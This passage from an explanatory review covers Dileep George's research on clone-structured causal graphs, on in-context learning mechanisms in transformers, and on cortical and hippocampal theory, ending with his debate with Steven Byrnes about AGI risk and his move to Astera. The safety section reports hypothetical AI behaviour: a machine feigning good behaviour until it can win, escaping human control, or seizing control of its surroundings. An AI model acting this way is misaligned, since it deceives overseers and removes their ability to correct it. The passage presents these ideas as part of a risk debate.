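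This is the best support so far for something like slots in a large transformer, although Yang and colleagues were not testing George's theory. The evidence comes from one model on one simple task. The role representations also kept some information about the particular tokens, so the slots were not fully abstract. Because the model had only two short rules to choose between, the experiment provides little evidence about whether many stored templates compete to explain a prompt.

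The middle-layer heads were mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across all the model's heads, scores for the middle-layer heads' behaviour had a correlation of only 0.13 with induction scores, but 0.82 with scores for function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. Adding this encoding to a prompt without useful examples can make a model perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the importance of induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. Some heads score highly on both measures, so the researchers also disabled each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. With those heads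 spared, in models above one billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

Much of the conflict with earlier work comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million weights, induction heads affected that measure more than function-vector heads did, but the measure is a poor guide to how well a model learns from examples. Induction heads may still matter during training. The developers of the Pythia models saved copies throughout training, and in these models induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, just as accuracy on tasks taught by example began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and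 many of them had started out as induction heads.

These results are evidence against literal copying as the main mechanism in larger models. They are consistent with the idea that a model retrieves a representation of the task, as a CSCG retrieves a schema. But a representation of "give the opposite word" doesn't have to contain slots, so the results don't show how a model attaches new symbols to a template.

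Research on binding addresses that step more directly. In language models, binding means keeping track of which items in a prompt belong together. Given a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Tim loves tea", a model has to connect Tim with tea. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. All nine were tested on two binding tasks, and two of the models were tested on ten.

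Earlier studies had suggested that a model remembers the position of the relevant clause (the third, say) and retrieves the item there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which different retrieval methods predict different answers after patching. With 20 clauses, position worked well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which finds the clause containing the word in the question, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer token. The researchers modelled the score of the answer in clause i as

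$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three mechanisms select, and the w terms are learned weights. The weights for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depend on the clause. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also favours neighbouring clauses. On one task with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The earlier view, in which the model retrieves exactly the item at the selected position, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the answer's position in its clause.

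Swaminathan and colleagues had predicted that transformers would select by both position and content, and this experiment is the clearest quantitative evidence that they do. But the models only had to look up pairs stated in the prompt, not apply a learned procedure such as reversal, so the experiment tested binding but not the use of a schema.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They then swapped the internal representation of one token's role and measured how often the answer switched to the other rule. In transformers, the switch rate was near zero with 200 distinct training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the rate rose from 5% with two rules to 95% with ten.

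Li and Webb also trained models on data in which some tokens only played role A and others only role B. When this applied to every token, the models still scored almost perfectly on familiar assignments, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. With a small vocabulary, they failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Dedieu and colleagues' model had failed in a similar way when colours appeared in unfamiliar regions. In both cases, good performance on new examples hid the models' dependence on which symbols had filled which roles in training.

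Surprisingly, a plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, on this task and on a binding task. Attention is therefore not necessary for role representations, at least on prompts of five tokens, though the transformer learned in about half as many steps. The small transformers represented roles in a similar way to Llama, but they applied the rule by rotating their internal representations, without Llama's specialised middle and late heads. Transformers can thus solve the same kind of problem in different ways, so success on a rebinding task does not establish that a model uses the mechanism George's group proposed.

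### A CSCG that learns from images

Other researchers have meanwhile made the CSCG itself more like a neural network. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, July 2026) presents a version trained by gradient descent instead of EM. The group was based mainly at German research institutions and did not include George.

Their version can learn from images because it allows uncertainty about what the agent has observed. An image encoder assigns each picture a probability of belonging to each of a small set of learned codes, and every latent state produces one code. The model updates its belief α about the current state after each action:

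$$\alpha_{n+1}(k) = \rho_{n+1}(k)\sum_j \alpha_n(j)\,T_{a_n jk}$$

Here ρ(k) is the probability that the new image belongs to state k's code. In the original CSCG it could only be 1 or 0. The whole calculation is differentiable, meaning a small change in the encoder or in T has a calculable effect on the result. Gradient descent can therefore train both together, using errors in predicting the sequence to improve the encoder.

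Nikzad and colleagues tested the model on four grid worlds with 16 to 87 places. Each place had a digit, many places shared the same digit, and every visit showed a different handwritten image of that digit. The model recovered every true connection between places. Its raw graph also contained many false connections, but after the researchers removed rarely used transitions, at most 5% of the remaining connections were false.

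This removes the original model's reliance on EM and on a ready-made set of symbols. The memory problem remains because T still has an entry for every pair of states. The largest test used only 151 states, and the researchers still had to choose the number of clones by hand. By contrast, the 2024 transformer avoids the full transition table but accepts only discrete observations. Nikzad and colleagues did not test rebinding, so it is unknown whether a CSCG trained this way can reuse a map when the images change.

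## Brain theory, views on language models and the move to Astera, 2024 to 2026

George's group continued to work on the brain while other researchers looked for slots inside transformers. Much of this work had begun at Vicarious. The clearest example is a theory of the visual cortex, which Vicarious released as a preprint in September 2020. *Science Advances* published it in February 2025, with all six authors listing Google DeepMind as their affiliation.

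### From a vision model to cortical circuits

The theory builds on the recursive cortical network (RCN), a vision model that Vicarious had used to break text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025) asked what computations the RCN needs to interpret an image and which parts of the brain have the right connections to perform them.

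The RCN describes an image as contours and surfaces. Its contour hierarchy builds objects from parts such as corners, and corners from short line segments. At each level, a pool groups variants of the same feature, such as a line shifted slightly left or right, so that small distortions don't prevent recognition. Lateral connections between pools favour variants that form a continuous contour. A separate grid represents surface appearance as changing smoothly except where a contour interrupts it.

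The RCN interprets an image by working backwards from pixels to objects. It uses belief propagation, in which connected variables repeatedly exchange messages about how likely each is to be on. This method isn't guaranteed to find the right answer in a network with loops, such as the RCN, but it often works well in practice.

A small example from the paper shows why messages must travel in both directions. Feature a turns on pixels f and e, feature c turns on e and g, and feature b turns on all three. When all three pixels are on, every feature receives support in the first upward pass and becomes active. The features then send messages back down, and those that account for the same pixels compete for the evidence. Feature b accounts for all three pixels by itself, so a and c lose their support, an effect called explaining away.

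The reason b wins is that each feature is unlikely beforehand. If each has an independent 10% chance of being present, and always turns on its pixels, the two simplest explanations have these probabilities:

$$P(b \text{ alone}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$$

$$P(a \text{ and } c \text{ without } b) = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$$

Feature b alone is therefore nine times as probable. When two explanations are almost equally probable, a small disturbance can switch the network from one to the other.

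George and colleagues then matched these computations to the cortex, whose neurons form six layers and cluster into vertical columns. In their theory, a whole column represents one yes-or-no variable, such as whether a line at a certain angle is present. Its layers handle different kinds of evidence about that variable. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to and between cortical areas, manages the competition between explanations.

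| Part of the circuit | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Adds up the evidence arriving from below |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Check whether the feature joins up with its neighbours, pool its variants and send the result to the next area |
| Layer 1 | Carries feedback from higher areas |
| Layer 5 | Combines feedback with the other evidence and sends the resulting belief to the thalamus |
| Layer 6 | Sends the feedback that controls the thalamus's gating |
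| Thalamus | Divides the evidence among competing explanations before it reaches the next area |

The theory also includes clones, which are neurons in layers 2 and 3 that receive the same input from below but have different lateral connections. They allow one line segment to take part in several different contours. A CSCG similarly uses clones to place one observation in several sequences. George and colleagues connected clones to the finding that neurons descended from the same parent cell often share a preference, such as for lines at one angle. They proposed that the vertical connections within a column are wired in advance during development, and that experience shapes the lateral ones.

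They set out to explain visual effects such as the subjective contour, an edge that people see where the image has none. Four black discs, each with a quarter cut out, can make a white square seem to lie on top of them. In the RCN, the cut-outs provide evidence for four corners, and the corners make a square probable. Feedback then makes the square's sides more probable at the lower level. The lateral connections select line segments that would join the corners, and the corresponding columns become active even though the image is blank there. These columns should respond later to an illusory edge than to a printed one, because the signal has to travel up the hierarchy and back.

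According to the theory, only one variant in a pool can be correct at a time, so the variants should inhibit one another. Recordings from layers 2 and 3 are consistent with this. The theory also has layer 5 making the same kind of selection with feedback added, so George and colleagues predicted a similar pattern of inhibition there. Detailed data on layer 5 were missing, but physiologists could check the prediction.

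A prediction of this kind is a better test of the theory than agreement with known anatomy, which the researchers used to build it. But a positive result would fit any theory in which layer 5 repeats the circuitry above it. The theory is also harder to refute because some of its assignments are flexible. For example, the step that passes feedback from a pool to its variants could take place in layer 3 or layer 5. The RCN's success on vision tests shows that the computations work, but not that the cortex performs them.

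### Place cells and a test in mice

The group's theory of the hippocampus has had a more direct test. *Space is a latent sequence* (Vasudeva Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2024), also in *Science Advances*, developed the 2021 proposal. It deals with place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers usually plot a cell's activity on a floor plan and call the active area the cell's place field. They have found many oddities, including the route-dependent cells that the 2021 paper modelled.

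Vasudeva Raju and colleagues argued that the hippocampus learns sequences of observations and that a sense of space emerges from this learning, as a map does in a CSCG. If a place cell works like a clone, changing the shape of a room changes where the cell's preferred sequence occurs. Its field may then appear to move, stretch or split on the floor plan. Some of the oddities could therefore come from plotting responses to sequences as if they were responses to locations.

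Weinan Sun and colleagues compared this kind of model with mouse brains in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (*Nature*, 2025). They recorded thousands of neurons in CA1, part of the hippocampus, while mice learned two slightly different tracks in virtual reality. The tracks looked alike for much of their length but had rewards in different places, so a mouse had to remember which track it was on to collect rewards efficiently.

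At first, the neurons responded similarly to the parts that looked alike. As the mice learned, the responses became less and less correlated, until the same view produced almost unrelated activity on the two tracks. A CSCG trained on the task went through similar stages and ended with a similar separation. LSTMs and transformers trained by gradient descent did not naturally produce this separation.

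This is good evidence that the hippocampus gives separate states to identical observations in different contexts, which is the central idea of the CSCG. It is weaker evidence for the CSCG itself, because a recurrent neural network with a biologically plausible learning rule also reproduced the main results. The rule strengthened connections between neurons that were active together, so the brain could reach a CSCG-like result without anything resembling EM.

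The experiment also complicates the comparison between brains and transformers. In 2024, Dedieu and colleagues extracted a map from a transformer with an added bottleneck. An ordinary transformer may predict equally well but organise its internal states quite differently from a hippocampus.

### Schemas for goals

George's next collaboration extended schemas from maps to tasks. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026), first released in January, describes a model based on active inference. In this theory, an agent uses a model of the world both to interpret what it observes and to choose actions that should lead to the states it prefers.

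They simulated an existing experiment in which rodents looked for rewards in a maze of nine wells. The reward moved through four wells in a fixed order, A, B, C, D, and then back to A. In each new block of trials the four wells were in different places, but the order stayed the same. Rodents that had learned the pattern headed quickly for A after finding D, even in a new arrangement.

The simulated agent has two levels. The lower level contains a map of the maze's 105 locations, which the agent learns before the task begins. The upper level learns the abstract cycle of four goals. A table of probabilities, called the grounding likelihood, connects each goal to a location. When the wells change, the agent keeps the cycle and relearns the table. Van de Maele and colleagues compared this to relearning a schema's emission matrix, so it is essentially rebinding with places instead of words or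 colours.

The comparison agent uses a CSCG as its upper level, without the ability to rebind. After training on two blocks, this agent learned two separate cycles, one for each set of wells. The schema agent learned a single cycle that applied to both, and it outperformed agents without schemas even when those agents had trained on more data. This fairly demonstrates what rebinding adds, but it doesn't show that the new model is better than a CSCG with rebinding.

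In a harder version of the task, the agent must visit the goals in the order A, B, C, B. At B, it has to go to C if it came from A, and to A if it came from C. Van de Maele and colleagues solved this by using clones again, with two for each goal at the upper level.

Some of the model's units also tracked how far the agent had progressed towards its next goal, regardless of where the goal was, as neurons in the rodents' medial frontal cortex do. Van de Maele and colleagues described the match as qualitative and their account as a candidate explanation. Their simulations covered only one schema at a time, so their agent did not have to choose between several, unlike Guntupalli and colleagues' agent in 2023.

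### Language models as airships

George's research on in-context learning did not persuade him that language models were the route to AGI. His March 2023 blog post, *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI*, compares companies such as OpenAI to airship makers. Airships carried passengers and made their builders successful long before aeroplanes could compete, and the builders could keep making them bigger and more powerful without understanding much about how birds fly. The post likens George and other researchers with different designs to the Wright brothers, whose machines performed far worse at first but eventually overtook airships.

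Under this analogy, language models can be very useful, and George has used them himself. In October 2025 he described making a comic website by giving instructions to an AI coding tool. He wrote that the process felt "magical" at times, provided one was willing to settle for "good enough". At a workshop at the Simons Institute, a centre for computer science theory in Berkeley, George said that language models do understand, but "in a way that's very different from how humans understand".

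In March 2025 another researcher suggested that transformers led the field mainly because they suited the available hardware. George replied that building hardware for a different algorithm was an engineering problem that money could solve. He asked which existing model the researcher would bet on scaling up, and offered to raise the money for it. The challenge is reasonable, but it also applies to his own models, because nobody has shown that the CSCG can compete with transformers on the broad range of tasks people use them for.

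In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong writer called djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. If the airship comparison implies that language models can't do original science, these results contradict it.

The narrower claim that a more efficient design might overtake transformers is still plausible, because solving hard problems after enormous amounts of training doesn't refute George's older argument about learning from few examples. But it is a weaker claim than the one about aeroplanes, which could do things that no airship could. The new design would also have to catch up with transformers, which are improving quickly.

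### Which should come first, the algorithm or its motives?

George has been optimistic about the risks of AGI for at least a decade. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’* (George, 2016), he considered a robot that is asked to dry up a spill and goes on to dry up the oceans. He thought a robot clever enough to find a way to do this would very likely understand why it was a problem. He expected AGI to come slowly, through a series of milestones that researchers would share and celebrate, with common sense among the problems they would have to solve. He was more worried about automation displacing workers, and supported government schemes to help them.

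He took a similar position in a May 2024 interview with Daniel Faggella for the podcast *The Trajectory*. George wanted AI to remain a tool that serves people, and saw no reason to build a successor that would make them obsolete. He argued that because development would be gradual, people would notice problems as they appeared and adapt.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, answered that George was doing things in the wrong order. Both think that the cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm and that future AGI may use something similar instead of a language model. But Byrnes argues that this algorithm would give a machine a powerful model of the world without giving it safe motives, so he wants researchers to find out how to design those motives before they work out the algorithm.

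He bases the distinction on the brain, where, in his view, innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for company come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie outside the cortex. A complete theory of the cortex would therefore leave the problem of motives almost entirely unsolved. Engineers could not leave motives out, because a machine that invents things or plans over long periods has to pursue goals. Even a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous. For example, a machine driven by curiosity might try to control its surroundings so that nobody could deprive it of interesting things to do.

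George's example of the oceans therefore has a gap, because a machine may understand why people object to something and still not care. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that someone can be competent without caring about others. A machine that understands its instructions could still pursue a different goal, so George's argument works only against the concern that a machine will misunderstand them.

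Byrnes also doubts that gradual development would give people enough time. He argues that the important interval is between when a new kind of AI causes problems everyone can see and when it can escape human control. He thinks this interval might last a couple of years or not exist at all. Few people would pay attention to the new algorithm until it outperformed existing AI, and companies could then quickly run it on the chips and software they had already built for other models. A capable machine with bad motives would also have reason to behave well until it could win, so the danger could grow without a series of worsening accidents.

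He also objects, for a separate reason, to the hope of keeping AI as a tool. If an AI could found and run a company as well as the best entrepreneurs, somebody would use thousands of copies to start thousands of companies. The owner could not follow what each one was doing, and competitors who supervised their AIs less would move faster. People would no longer be making the decisions, even if the AIs might still nominally be tools.

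These arguments are strong against the general claim that people can deal with problems as they arise, but the case against George's research depends on more assumptions. Byrnes explicitly assumes that human researchers will build AGI from a cortex-like algorithm rather than from language models. The progress of language models in 2026 makes that less likely, and if language models lead to AGI first, the order in which neuroscientists make their discoveries matters less. Byrnes's claim that studying the cortex hardly helps with motives also depends on how cleanly the brain separates learning from drives.

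Between November 2025 and February 2026, George promoted a blog post about the opposite danger, "the risks of *not* building AGI". In 2016 he had named climate change and disease among the problems that superintelligent AI could help to solve, so delaying it could prolong them. This doesn't settle his disagreement with Byrnes, who accepts that people should eventually build AGI but is arguing about what they should learn first.

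### Astera

George left Google to pursue brain-inspired AI on a larger scale. On 25 February 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced that George would become head of AI at the Astera Institute, a research organisation co-founded by Jed McCaleb. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, George's colleague since Vicarious, joined as research lead to develop world models that use several levels of latent variables for long-range planning. Astera committed more than $1 billion over the next decade to the effort, which also includes a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her research on how neural activity produces perception.

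McCaleb argues for the project partly as diversification, because companies are putting most of their money into larger transformers and other promising designs receive little attention. He listed long-range planning, continual learning, learning from few examples and reliable generalisation as abilities that current systems lack. Mathematical results later in the year make some of that list look too sweeping, but the case for funding neglected approaches doesn't depend on transformers having failed.

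He also presented the work as a contribution to safety. Researchers don't know how to keep an AI's goals aligned with human values in unfamiliar situations, and they can't reliably explain a model's decisions. McCaleb suggested that designs based on the brain might be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". There is some support for this when it comes to understanding a system, since a person can read a small CSCG's graph as a map but can't read a transformer's weights that way. It is uncertain whether a much larger system would stay as legible.

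The argument is weaker on goals. A machine that perceives and reasons like a person need not have human goals, which was Byrnes's point about the cortex. Astera's research plans address how an agent connects rewards with the actions that earned them, but the announcement doesn't explain what those rewards should be or how they would produce concern for people. Astera's commitment to open science makes it more important to solve this problem first. If its researchers published a powerful learning algorithm before anyone knew how to give it safe goals, others could use it right away.

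Astera's *Neuro-AI* page describes research questions but lists no papers or models. Astera says its teams can work on difficult problems without pressure to publish, so a first year without listed results is weak evidence of slow progress. The paper on schemas and active inference came out just before the announcement, and its October 2026 version still gave George's affiliation as Google. Astera plans to measure its progress on tasks where people do much better than the best existing AI.
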